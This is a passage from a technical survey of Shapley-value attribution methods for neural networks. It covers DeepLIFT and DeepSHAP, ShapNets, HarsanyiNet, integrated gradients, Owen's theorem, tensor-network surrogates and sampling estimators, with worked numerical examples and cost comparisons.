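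The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a finer rule for each unit doesn't always bring the network's attributions closer to the exact values. For the worked network, RevealCancel with its two parts kept separate gives (1.0, −0.25), and Rescale gives (1.5, −0.75). For each feature, the two rules are off by 0.25 in opposite directions.

### A published claim of exactness for ReLU networks

The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey makes the stronger claim that DeepSHAP, which it describes as an extension of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, has no approximation error for linear models or for "the composition of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline". The claim is correct for linear models but false as written for ReLU layers. For ReLU(2·x1 − x2), which consists of one linear layer and one ReLU, Rescale gives (2, −1), but the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5).

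The survey may describe a version of DeepSHAP that uses RevealCancel or exact values for each layer. That version would pass this test but fail on the network in the worked example, which has only one more ReLU.

The claim also conflicts with the hardness results. In Yamazaki and Matsui's one-unit game, the extra feature's Shapley value is below 1/2 exactly when a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, and if the survey's claim were true, a single backward pass would decide it. For the list 1, 2, 3, which has such a split, the exact value is 5/12 and Rescale gives 6/13. For the list 1, 2, 4, which has none, the exact value is 1/2 and Rescale gives 7/15. Because 7/15 is below 1/2, using Rescale for this test would lead to the wrong conclusion that the second list has an equal split.

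For a composition of linear and ReLU layers, the result equals the Shapley value if no ReLU unit switches between active and inactive on any coalition. Without that condition, the result still satisfies efficiency but may not equal the Shapley value.

### Two networks with the same function

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same Shapley values. But attributions from a backward pass also depend on how the network computes the function.

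Shrikumar and colleagues compute the minimum of two numbers as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). Swapping x1 and x2 gives x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), which has the same output for every input. At (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the ReLU in either network receives 0 for both the input and the reference, so Rescale uses the ordinary derivative, which most software sets to 0 at 0. The first network then gives x1 all the credit, (1, 0), and the second gives it all to x2, (0, 1). The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) because the two features play the same role, so Rescale violates the symmetry property. RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5) for both networks.

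These two networks disagree only when the ReLU's input is the same in both runs, so one might dismiss the problem as a quirk of ties. But a third way to compute the minimum disagrees more widely. It handles positive and negative parts separately:

```
min(x1, x2) = min(ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2)) − max(ReLU(−x1), ReLU(−x2))
```

The minimum and maximum on the right again use one ReLU each. The output rises from −1 at the reference (−1, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). The network of Shrikumar and colleagues gives the attributions (1.5, 0.5), which happen to be the exact Shapley values. In the new network, the minimum of the positive parts rises from 0 to 1, which Rescale attributes to x2. The maximum of the negative parts falls from 1 to 0, which Rescale attributes to x1, so the attributions are (1, 1).

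Subtracting the new network from the original gives a network whose output is always zero. Rescale still assigns 0.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2, although neither feature has any effect. This violates the null player property, and the efficiency check can't detect it because the attributions sum to the correct total of zero.

Rewriting a network without changing its function can also make its attributions exact. The network in the worked example computes the same function as the single unit ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 0.25), because the outer ReLU outputs zero whenever the inner one does. RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values, (1.25, −0.5), on the single unit. Rescale gives (1.5, −0.75) on both versions.

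Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the same attributions for equivalent networks. They suggest using it to debug models or find scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to use a method that has this guarantee and run it until it converges, or to use a model that people can interpret directly.

### ShapNets: a few features per module

Another option is to design the network so that its attributions are exact. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, limit how many features each nonlinear operation can combine. Their networks, called ShapNets, consist of modules that each take at most k features as input, usually two to four. Each module contains a small neural network that can compute any function of those features. The module runs this network on every coalition of its input features, at most 2^k of them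 (16 when k is 4), and applies the Shapley formula directly. All other features get an attribution of zero for that module.

A Shallow ShapNet adds up the results of many such modules. If one module takes x1 and x2, another x2 and x3, and another x1 and x3, the attribution of x1 is the sum of its values in the two modules that take it. This sum is the exact Shapley value because Shapley values are linear. The network in the worked example has only two features, so it would fit in one module, and that module would repeat the four-row calculation from the beginning.

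The whole model can only be a sum of functions of at most k features each. With k = 2, it can't represent a rule that needs three features at once. Covering every pair of pixels in a 784-pixel image would take 306,936 modules. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which a Shallow ShapNet correctly classified only 40% of handwritten digits and 20% of CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would get 10%.

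Wang and colleagues also built Deep ShapNets, in which the attributions from one layer of modules become the inputs of the next. The pairing of features changes from layer to layer, as in the fast Fourier transform, so with two features per module, eight features can all interact after three layers. This makes the model more flexible but requires the chain rule again. The attributions still satisfy efficiency and are zero for features that equal their reference values, but they are no longer exact Shapley values.

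### HarsanyiNet: units that need all their inputs

HarsanyiNet allows interactions among any number of features and restricts their form instead. It relies on a way of rewriting the Shapley value that John Harsanyi published in 1963. The Harsanyi interaction I(S) is the part of a coalition's effect that its smaller subsets don't account for:

```
I(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over nonempty L ⊊ S of I(L)
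φ_i  = Σ over S containing i of  I(S) / |S|
```

The second line splits each interaction's value equally among its members. In the worked network, the interaction is 1.75 for x1 alone, 0 for x2 alone, and 0.75 − 1.75 − 0 = −1 for the pair. So x1 gets 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 and x2 gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which are the exact Shapley values.

Finding the interactions of an ordinary network with n features takes 2^n runs. HarsanyiNet avoids this because each hidden unit represents one interaction. A unit computes a weighted sum of a chosen set of units in the previous layer, sets the sum to zero if any of those units is zero, and then applies a ReLU. Setting one feature to its reference value therefore turns off every unit that depends on it, directly or through earlier layers. If all the features that a unit depends on are present, the unit has its normal value regardless of the other features. The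 unit thus acts as a logical AND over its features, and its only nonzero interaction is the one among all of them.

The network's output is a weighted sum of all its hidden units, including those in early layers, so linearity applies again. To get the attributions, the program multiplies each unit's value by its output weight and divides the result equally among the features that the unit depends on. For example, a unit with value 6 and weight 0.5 that depends on three features adds 1 to each feature's attribution. This takes one forward pass and very little extra arithmetic.

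HarsanyiNet can represent at most as many interactions as it has hidden units. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the ordinary trained networks they examined had only a few strong interactions and most were close to zero. HarsanyiNet classified 99% of the digits and 89% of the photographs correctly, which supports the argument for tasks of that size.

HarsanyiNet also uses a fixed reference of zero. For images, ordinary convolution, ReLU and pooling layers first turn the pixels into a grid of features, and HarsanyiNet treats each position in that grid as an input. Its Shapley values are exact for those positions, not for the pixels. Passing them back to the pixels would again require a chain rule that doesn't hold in general.

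A network has to be built as a ShapNet or a HarsanyiNet before it is trained. During training, HarsanyiNet also learns which earlier units feed into each unit, using a smooth substitute for the AND operation because the exact one is hard to train. An existing network, such as a trained ResNet50, has neither small modules nor AND units, and neither method provides a way to convert it. One could train a HarsanyiNet to imitate its outputs, but the exact Shapley values would then be for the HarsanyiNet, not for the original network.

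## Can ordinary gradients produce Shapley values?

ShapNets and HarsanyiNet obtain exact Shapley values by changing the network. Another option is to keep the network and its derivatives unchanged and average ordinary gradients taken at many points. Every neural network library can compute these gradients, and away from kinks they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Their average can equal the Shapley value, but only if they are gradients of the right function, which for most networks is not the network itself.

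### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line from the reference r to the input x. Writing F for the network's output, they define

```
IG_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i ( r + α·(x − r) ) dα
```

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

```
IG_i ≈ (x_i − r_i) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1..m} ∂F/∂x_i ( r + (k/m)·(x − r) )
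```

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass.

In the worked network, the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α). The inner ReLU receives α, and the outer one receives α − 0.25. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) while α is below 0.25 and (2, −1) above it. The average is three quarters of (2, −1), so integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.75). With ten steps, eight points lie above 0.25, and the sum gives (1.6, −0.8).

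The integral satisfies efficiency, so we can check whether the sum has enough steps by comparing its total with the change in output. Here the total is 0.8 instead of 0.75. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass per reference.

For the worked network, the Rescale rule also gives (1.5, −0.75). When an activation is applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, its average derivative along the line is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. By linearity, the two methods agree on every network with one hidden layer and a linear output. The worked network has two ReLUs, one inside the other, but the methods still agree because the inner one stays on along the whole line and so is linear there.

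In deeper networks the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

```
f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )
```

At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, which happens to match the Shapley values exactly. For the network in the worked example, integrated gradients is off by 0.25 per feature, so a method can give equivalent networks the same attributions without being exact.

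### Features divided into infinitesimal parts

Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and economists later applied to cost sharing. The Shapley value becomes the Aumann–Shapley value when each feature is divided into infinitely many small parts.

Suppose we split the change in each feature into K equal parts, treat every part as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's parts. For the worked network, K = 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values, (1.25, −0.5). With K = 2, there are four players, and the six distinct orders of half-steps give (1.33, −0.58). As K grows, the result approaches (1.5, −0.75). When many small parts are added in random order, about the same fraction of each feature's change has been added at any moment, so the mixed inputs stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the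 input. Each new part then changes the output by the derivative at that point times the size of the part.

Integrated gradients has its own versions of efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. This is consistent with the theorem that only the Shapley value has all four, because the theorem covers rules that use only the outputs of the 2^n coalitions, and integrated gradients also uses the function between them. For example, 1.75·x1 − x1·x2 has the same four coalition outputs as the worked network, and so the same Shapley values, but integrated gradients gives (1.25, −0.5) for this function and (1.5, −0.75) for the network.

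Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements. One of them uses linearity, efficiency, the null player property and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. Such theorems identify a method but don't show that its attributions are useful. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about attribution axioms in general.

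Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ greatly for the same feature. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), x1 is the smaller number along the whole line from the reference to the input, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Shapley values better reflect what happens when a feature is missing, because setting x2 to its reference value would reduce the output to 0.

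They also object to the unrealistic mixtures of input and reference that Shapley values require, but the straight line has a similar problem. It passes through dimmed photographs and, for a yes-or-no feature, meaningless values such as 0.4. Shapley values don't need these in-between values, because they use only the two end values of each feature.

Integrated gradients can still be useful when it differs from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the information from atoms and pairs of atoms.

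### Expected gradients and networks without bias terms

Averaging integrated gradients over a background set of 100 references, with 50 steps each, takes 5,000 backward passes. Expected gradients, also called GradientSHAP, draws a random reference and a random point on its line together, and takes one gradient for each pair:

```
φ_i ≈ (1/M) · Σ_{k=1..M} (x_i − r_i^k) · ∂F/∂x_i ( r^k + α_k·(x − r^k) )
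```

Here r^k is the k-th reference drawn and α_k is a random number between 0 and 1. The user can choose M freely, so a large background set does not by itself require more passes.

For the worked network with references (0, 0) and (1, 0), a single draw with reference (0, 0) gives (0, 0) when α is below 0.25 and (2, −1) otherwise. A draw with reference (1, 0) always gives (0, −1). The average over draws approaches (0.75, −0.875), but the marginal Shapley values are (0.625, −0.75). More draws reduce the noise but don't remove this difference, because the method estimates an average of Aumann–Shapley values. With M = 200, the standard error for x1 is about 0.07, which is already smaller than the 0.125 difference from its Shapley value. The attributions also satisfy efficiency only on average across runs.

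Integrated gradients needs just one pass if the reference is zero and the network is a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add). Doubling such a network's input doubles its output, so its gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, except at zero itself. Integrated gradients therefore equals gradient times input. Hesse and colleagues proposed in 2021 to train networks without bias terms for this reason.

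Removing the −0.25 from the worked network gives such a network, and integrated gradients then splits the attribution between the inputs in the same wrong way as gradient times input. The shortcut also fails for any other reference, so it cannot handle an ordinary background set.

### Owen's theorem

Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that integrating a gradient does give the exact Shapley value, if the gradient is that of a different function. This function is the multilinear extension of the coalition game. It takes a probability p_i for each feature and returns the expected output when each feature is present independently with its own probability:

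```
V(p) = Σ over S ⊆ N of  v(S) · Π_{i in S} p_i · Π_{i not in S} (1 − p_i)
```

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, state the theorem as

```
φ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂p_i (t, t, …, t) dt
```

The integral runs along the diagonal, where all features have the same probability t. In the worked network, only two coalitions have a nonzero output, so

```
V = 1.75·p1·(1 − p2) + 0.75·p1·p2 = 1.75·p1 − p1·p2
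```

The derivative with respect to p1 is 1.75 − p2, which becomes 1.75 − t on the diagonal and integrates to 1.25. The derivative with respect to p2 is −p1, which becomes −t and integrates to −0.5. These integrals are the exact Shapley values.

To see why the theorem holds, we can give every feature an independent, uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already present with probability t. The derivative of V with respect to p_i is the expected marginal contribution of i to the random coalition of features already present, and the integral averages it over arrival times. For a particular coalition of s other features, the integral of t^s·(1 − t)^(n−s−1) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

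A program can also compute the derivative as a difference. V is linear in each p_i, so its derivative with respect to p_i is V with feature i present minus V with it absent. In an appendix, Heidari and Rabusseau instead subtract V with feature i present with probability t. This multiplies the integrand by 1 − t and would give 0.71 for x1 instead of 1.25. Their formula for their large experiments is correct.

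### The average mask and the average over masks

Integrated gradients and Owen's formula both integrate a gradient along a diagonal, but they use different masks. A mask is a list with one number per feature, where 1 means the actual value, 0 means the reference value, and a number in between means a mixture. At point t on the diagonal, integrated gradients gives the network a single mask in which every entry is t. Owen's formula averages the network's outputs over random masks of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 with probability t. The average of those random masks is the single mask that integrated gradients uses.

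In the worked network, the average mask halfway along the path gives the input (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 0.25. The four masks of zeros and ones give outputs of 0, 1.75, 0 and 0.75, which average to 0.625. The results differ because the network is nonlinear, so evaluating it at the average mask is not the same as averaging its outputs over the four masks.

The two methods agree if the model is multilinear in the mask, which means that changing one entry while holding the others fixed changes the output along a straight line. The model then equals its own multilinear extension. A product of two features has this property. Take the earlier product whose factors go from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, and call them x1 and x2. The masked product is

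```
(1 + 2·p1) · (2 + 2·p2)
```

With independent random masks, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, which is the same expression. The derivative with respect to p1 is 2·(2 + 2·p2), which averages to 6 along the diagonal. The derivative with respect to p2 is 2·(1 + 2·p1), which averages to 4. So integrated gradients, Owen's formula and the Shapley formula all divide the rise of 10 into 6 and 4.

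Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values for x1·x2 at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), but not for x1²·x2. With the square, integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley values are still (1/2, 1/2) because squaring doesn't change 0 or 1. The two methods can still agree when a model isn't multilinear. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, both give each feature the change in its own function, even if that function is nonlinear.

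### What a backward pass would save

If a program can compute V quickly, reverse-mode automatic differentiation makes Owen's formula efficient to evaluate. At each integration point, one backward pass computes the derivatives for all n features, and this takes a small multiple of the work needed to compute V.

About n/2 points are enough to compute the integral exactly. Along the diagonal, each derivative is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature takes a weighted sum of the values at m specific points, and this sum equals the integral for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. For a 784-pixel image, 392 points are therefore enough. The worked network needs only one point, t = 0.5, where the gradient of V is (1.25, −0.5).

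The difficulty is computing V. For a general network, the only known exact method is to sum over all 2^n coalition outputs. Those outputs could go straight into the Shapley formula, so Owen's theorem would save no computation. The hardness results for single-reference values also rule out a polynomial-time method for computing V for every ReLU network, unless P = NP. Random masks can be used to estimate V, but that is a sampling method. Using the theorem exactly requires a model whose extension has a short formula.

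### Product games

The extension is short when each coalition's output is a product with one factor per feature. Let u_j be the factor when feature j is present and w_j the factor when it is absent. With independent masks, V is the product of the expected factors, so it takes about n multiplications instead of 2^n terms. *QuadraSHAP* applies Owen's formula to such games:

```
φ_i = (u_i − w_i) · ∫₀¹ Π_{j ≠ i} [ (1 − t)·w_j + t·u_j ] dt
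```

The worked network is a product game for this input and reference, since V = p1·(1.75 − p2). The factor for x1 is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the factor for x2 is 0.75 when present and 1.75 when absent. The formula gives 1·1.25 = 1.25 for x1 and −1·0.5 = −0.5 for x2. But we needed all four coalition outputs to find this factorization, and most networks don't factor this way.

Some other widely used models do, including the Cox model of survival times, Poisson regression, naive Bayes and some kernel methods. Decision trees are sums of such products, with one product per leaf. Whether the problem is tractable can depend on which output one explains. Logistic regression is a product of factors if one explains the odds, and a sum if one explains the log-odds. If one explains the probability, it is a single sigmoid unit, for which computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general.

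*QuadraSHAP* computes the products it needs directly instead of using automatic differentiation. At each integration point it multiplies all the factors together once, using logarithms so that long products don't overflow, and then removes each factor separately to get the product of the others. A second version handles zeros by multiplying the product of the factors before feature i by the product of those after it. A backward pass through a chain of multiplications would compute these same products, so the method saves as much computation as reverse-mode differentiation would.

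The largest test used a Cox model of brain-tumour patients with 396,065 DNA-methylation features and 30 background patients. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a consumer GPU. The paper also proves an error bound that can be computed from the factors beforehand. By this bound, 41 to 53 points were enough to guarantee an error of at most one millionth, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. These times exclude constructing the integration points. The guarantee does not cover rounding error, which probably explains why the largest difference from the exact run stayed at 1.75·10⁻⁷ even with much looser tolerances.

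The number of points needed depends more on how much the factors vary than on the number of features. In tests with 1,000 features, the median number of points guaranteed to be enough was 4 for a kernel model and 43 for logistic regression, compared with 500 for the exact calculation. Results checked afterwards showed that no input had needed more than 14.

### Tensor networks fitted to a model

Tensor networks cover more games than single products. A tensor network stores a large table, such as the 2^n coalition outputs, as a set of small arrays linked by shared indices. Multiplying the arrays and summing over the shared indices is called contraction. If each feature's array is given the pair (1 − p_i, p_i), contraction yields V(p) without writing out the table. With larger shared indices, the network can represent more complicated interactions but takes more computation.

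A trained neural network is not in this form, so TN-SHAP and TN-SHAP-G run it on a sample of inputs or coalitions, fit a tensor network to the outputs, and compute Shapley values for this surrogate. The values are exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's output is within ε of the original's for every coalition, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the original's. But the experiments usually report R², the share of the variation in outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Because R² is an average, it does not bound the error on the worst coalition.

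TN-SHAP, from *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026), contracts the surrogate twice at each of n points, once with feature i present and once with it absent. It then solves a linear system to recover feature i's total marginal contribution to coalitions of each size, and applies the Shapley weights. This takes 2n contractions per feature, or 2n² for all n features, and no automatic differentiation. *QuadraSHAP* points out that such systems become extremely sensitive to rounding as n grows, and that Gauss–Legendre quadrature would avoid them and halve the number of points.

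The printed TN-SHAP algorithm also omits a scaling factor that appears in the equation it implements. Following the algorithm as printed gives 0.375 for x1 in the worked network's game, and including the factor gives the correct value of 1.25.

On artificial multilinear functions, attribution with TN-SHAP took 3.5 milliseconds for 10 features and 19.7 for 50, excluding fitting. Heidari and colleagues also explained a small neural network on a diabetes dataset and compared the results with exact values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions are proportional. TN-SHAP scored 0.994 and took 2.8 milliseconds per input. KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, scored 0.990 with 100 network runs and took 87.5 milliseconds. Fitting the surrogate, which many nearby inputs shared, added 65.4 milliseconds per input to TN-SHAP's time and reduced its speedup from about 31 times to 1.3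 times. Someone explaining a single input would have to spend the full fitting time on it.

The important features were not always identified, even when the fit was good. In tests with 50 and 100 features, a tenth of which mattered, the average R² was between 0.90 and 1.00. But for one polynomial with 50 features, only 64% of the important features were recovered, even though the average R² was 0.90.

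TN-SHAP-G is designed for networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. Its surrogate has one array per node and connects the arrays the way the graph connects the nodes. On molecules with at most 20 atoms from a dataset of mutagenic compounds, its attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 to the exact Shapley values. For a graph transformer, in which every node can influence every other directly, the surrogate's R² was only 0.52 and the similarity 0.915, even after tuning.

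For protein graphs with 100 to 620 nodes, Heidari and Rabusseau first grouped the nodes into 12 to 18 regions. The surrogate's R² stayed above 0.8, and the attributions summed to the correct total within 10⁻⁵. There were no exact values to compare with at this size, so the accuracy of the individual attributions is unknown.

Again, fitting takes most of the time. In one comparison on 20 small molecules, the first explanation took 198 seconds with TN-SHAP-G and 11.6 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method that exploits the limited reach of each node. TN-SHAP-G became faster on average only after more than 20 queries about the same molecule, although a single query returns the values for all nodes. A setting that needs less computation cut the fitting time to about 4 seconds on a GPU.

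The three methods obtain the derivatives of V in different ways:

| Method | How it gets the derivatives | Largest reported size |
|---|---|---|
| *QuadraSHAP* | shared products, all features together | 396,065 features |
| TN-SHAP | two contractions per feature at each point | 100 features |
| TN-SHAP-G, in theory | intermediate results shared by all nodes | not applicable |
| TN-SHAP-G, large graphs | separate on/off difference for each node | 620 nodes |

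The shared version of TN-SHAP-G passes intermediate results up a tree and back down, much like a forward and a backward pass. For the large graphs, the printed formula instead requires evaluating the surrogate twice per node at each of 16 points, or 19,200 times for a 600-node graph.

None of the three uses automatic differentiation for these derivatives, and TN-SHAP could gain the most from it. With 50 features, TN-SHAP needs 5,000 contractions to explain one input. A contraction uses only additions and multiplications, so Baur and Strassen's bound applies. Computing a contraction and all its derivatives therefore takes at most four times the arithmetic of the contraction alone. With 25 Gauss–Legendre points, computing the same Shapley values would take no more arithmetic than 100 contractions.

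## How do cost and accuracy compare with sampling?

Random sampling is the main alternative to a backward pass, because most trained networks have no short formula for the multilinear extension. With enough runs, it can approximate the Shapley values as closely as the user likes.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling adds the n features one at a time in random orders. Each order takes about n runs of the network and gives one sample of every feature's marginal contribution.

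The average over orders is unbiased, so its expected value is the Shapley value even after a single order. With m independent orders, the standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contribution across orders. In the worked network, x1 contributes 1.75 or 0.75, so σ is 0.5. The standard error is 0.25 after four orders and 0.05 after 100.

The exact Shapley values of HarsanyiNets can be computed, so the error of sampling can be measured on images. In their designers' tests on handwritten digits, the root-mean-square error was 0.017 after 5,000 sampling iterations and 0.012 after 10,000. Doubling the iterations reduced the error by a factor of about 1.4, which is consistent with error falling as the inverse square root of the number of iterations.

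With a background set of B references, the program can either average over all B references at every step of one order or draw a new order for each reference. Both take about n·B runs to go through the background set, but drawing new orders gives B orders instead of one and is usually less noisy.

Following each order with its reverse also helps. Every other feature precedes feature i in exactly one of the two orders, so the average gives i half of each of its pairwise interactions, as the Shapley value does. If the network has no interactions among three or more features, one order and its reverse therefore give the exact values. The worked network meets this condition because it has only two features.

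Owen sampling estimates Owen's integral by random sampling. It draws a probability t between 0 and 1, includes each feature with that probability, and measures how the output changes when feature i is switched on or off. Switching each of the n features in turn takes n + 1 runs of the network per random mask.

### KernelSHAP and its successors

KernelSHAP's regression looks for the n numbers whose sums best reproduce the coalition outputs:

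```
minimise    Σ over S of  w(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]²
subject to  Σ_i φ_i = v(N) − v(∅)
where       w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]   and   s = |S|
```

The sum excludes the empty and full coalitions. When it includes all the others, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the worked network, the only others are {x1} and {x2}, which have equal weights and outputs of 1.75 and 0. Minimising (1.75 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.75 gives φ₁ = 1.25 and φ₂ = −0.5.

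KernelSHAP fits a regression to a sample of coalitions, so each run of the network informs the estimates for all features. Ancona and colleagues point out that the original version also used a lasso penalty, which biases the estimates by pulling small coefficients towards zero. Without that penalty, the estimates converge to the Shapley values.

Because of its weights, KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 784 features, about 14% of its draws contain either one feature or all but one. LeverageSHAP, introduced in 2025, samples coalitions according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly one observation can affect a regression. In this regression, that makes every coalition size equally likely. For n features, its accuracy guarantee requires a number of coalitions that grows roughly as n·log n.

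Regression-adjusted estimators build on maximum sample reuse (MSR), which takes a weighted average of the outputs of all sampled coalitions that contain feature i and subtracts a weighted average of the outputs of those that don't. MSR uses every run for every feature, but it is noisy because the outputs are often much larger than the differences between them. The adjusted estimators fit a simpler model to the outputs, compute that model's Shapley values exactly, and apply MSR only to the difference between the outputs and the simpler model's predictions. LinearMSR fits a linear model and TreeMSR fits decision trees.

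### The cost for a 784-pixel image

The table gives compute in forward passes and counts a backward pass as two. Two is a little high for attribution, which doesn't need gradients for the weights. Here, m is the number of sampled orders per reference, and M is the number of sampled coalitions.

| Method | Forward passes | 784 features, 100 references |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | B·2^n | about 10^238 |
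| Permutation sampling, m = 1 | B·n + 1 | 78,401 |
| Permutation sampling, m = 100 | B·(1 + m·(n − 1)) + 1 | 7,830,101 |
| KernelSHAP, default M = 2n + 2,048 | B·(M + 1) + 1 | 361,701 |
| DeepSHAP | 3B + 1 | 301 |

Every sampling option here takes at least 260 times as much work as DeepSHAP. Storing the references' values, as ONNXExplainer does, would reduce DeepSHAP's total from 301 to 201, while the duplicated rows in SHAP's code would raise it to 600.

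The gap depends mostly on the number of features, n, which appears in every sampling formula but not in DeepSHAP's. For a table with 16 features, permutation sampling with one order per reference takes 1,601 passes, about five times as many as DeepSHAP. For images, users often narrow the gap by treating patches of pixels as single features. With 64 patches, the same sampling method takes 6,401 passes.

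### An error that shrinks and one that stays

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Permutation sampling has zero bias and a variance of σ²/m. DeepSHAP with a fixed background set has zero variance, and its bias comes from the rules for single units and from the chain rule.

In the worked network with reference (0, 0), Rescale is off by 0.25 for each feature. Sampling four random orders gives a standard error of the same size, and more orders reduce it further. In general, the standard error falls to the size of Rescale's bias after about (σ/bias)² orders, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate from a single order. If the bias is a tenth of σ, that takes 100 orders. On a 784-pixel image with one reference, 100 orders take about 78,000 passes, compared with four for Rescale, so Rescale may still be more accurate for a user with a small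 compute budget.

Adding references doesn't remove DeepSHAP's bias, and the error that it does reduce affects sampling methods too.

Sampling error is easier to estimate than DeepSHAP's bias. A user can repeat a sampling method and estimate the error from the spread of the results. DeepSHAP returns the same attributions every time, and they always sum to the correct total, so its output doesn't show how large the bias is. Measuring the bias requires comparing the attributions with exact values or with a long sampling run.

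### DASP and a test on ordinary networks

Ancona and colleagues compared cost and accuracy with sampling in 2019 to test their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP estimates the average output over all coalitions of a given size by sending a mean and a variance forward through the network, and is neither a backpropagation method nor a sampling method.

To score feature i, DASP takes each coalition size k in turn and considers a random coalition of k of the other features. Let M now be the number of other features, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of their weighted inputs to a first-layer unit. With a reference of zeros, the random coalition's contribution to that unit has mean k·μ and variance k·σ²·(M − k)/(M − 1). DASP treats it as normally distributed. At a linear layer, it multiplies means by the weights and variances by the squared weights. For a ReLU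 that receives a normal input with mean a and standard deviation s, the mean output is

```
a · Φ(a/s) + s · φ(a/s)
```

where Φ and φ here are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. DASP does all this with and without feature i, subtracts the two mean outputs, and averages the differences over the coalition sizes.

The earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, shows how DASP's approximation causes error. When one other feature is present and x1 is absent, the ReLU's input is 1 or −1, so its true average output is 0.5. DASP replaces the two input values with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, which gives an average output of 0.399. When x1 is added, DASP gives 1.083 instead of the true average of 1. It therefore estimates x1's contribution in this case as 0.684 instead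 of 0.5.

The other two coalition sizes allow only one coalition each, so their terms are exact. DASP's attribution for x1 is therefore (1 + 0.684 + 1)/3 = 0.895, compared with a Shapley value of 0.833 and a Rescale attribution of 1. DASP's attributions for the three features sum to 1.12 instead of 1, so they do not satisfy efficiency.

The printed algorithm has a small error in its variance formula, which counts all the features, including the one just left out. The formula therefore gives a nonzero variance for the coalition of all the other features, although there is only one such coalition. In the example, this error would change the result for x1 from 0.895 to 0.790.

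For n features, DASP needs n² steps if it evaluates every coalition size, or K·n if it evaluates only K of them. Each step requires two propagations, one with the feature and one without, and propagating variances doubles the work again. For 784 pixels and ten coalition sizes, this is equivalent to about 31,000 ordinary forward passes for one reference.

The team compared DASP with Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients, occlusion (setting one feature at a time to zero), permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. They used three networks:

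| Task | Network | Features | Source of the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | fully connected | 18 | all 262,144 coalitions, for 100 test samples |
| Patterns in DNA | two convolutional layers and one dense layer | 200 positions | 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 sequences |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 784 pixels | about 6 million evaluations, for 50 images |

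Accuracy was measured by root-mean-square error and by rank correlation with the true Shapley values. DASP was closer to the true values than any of the backpropagation methods on all three tasks. Sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more evaluations. On the digit task, KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling.

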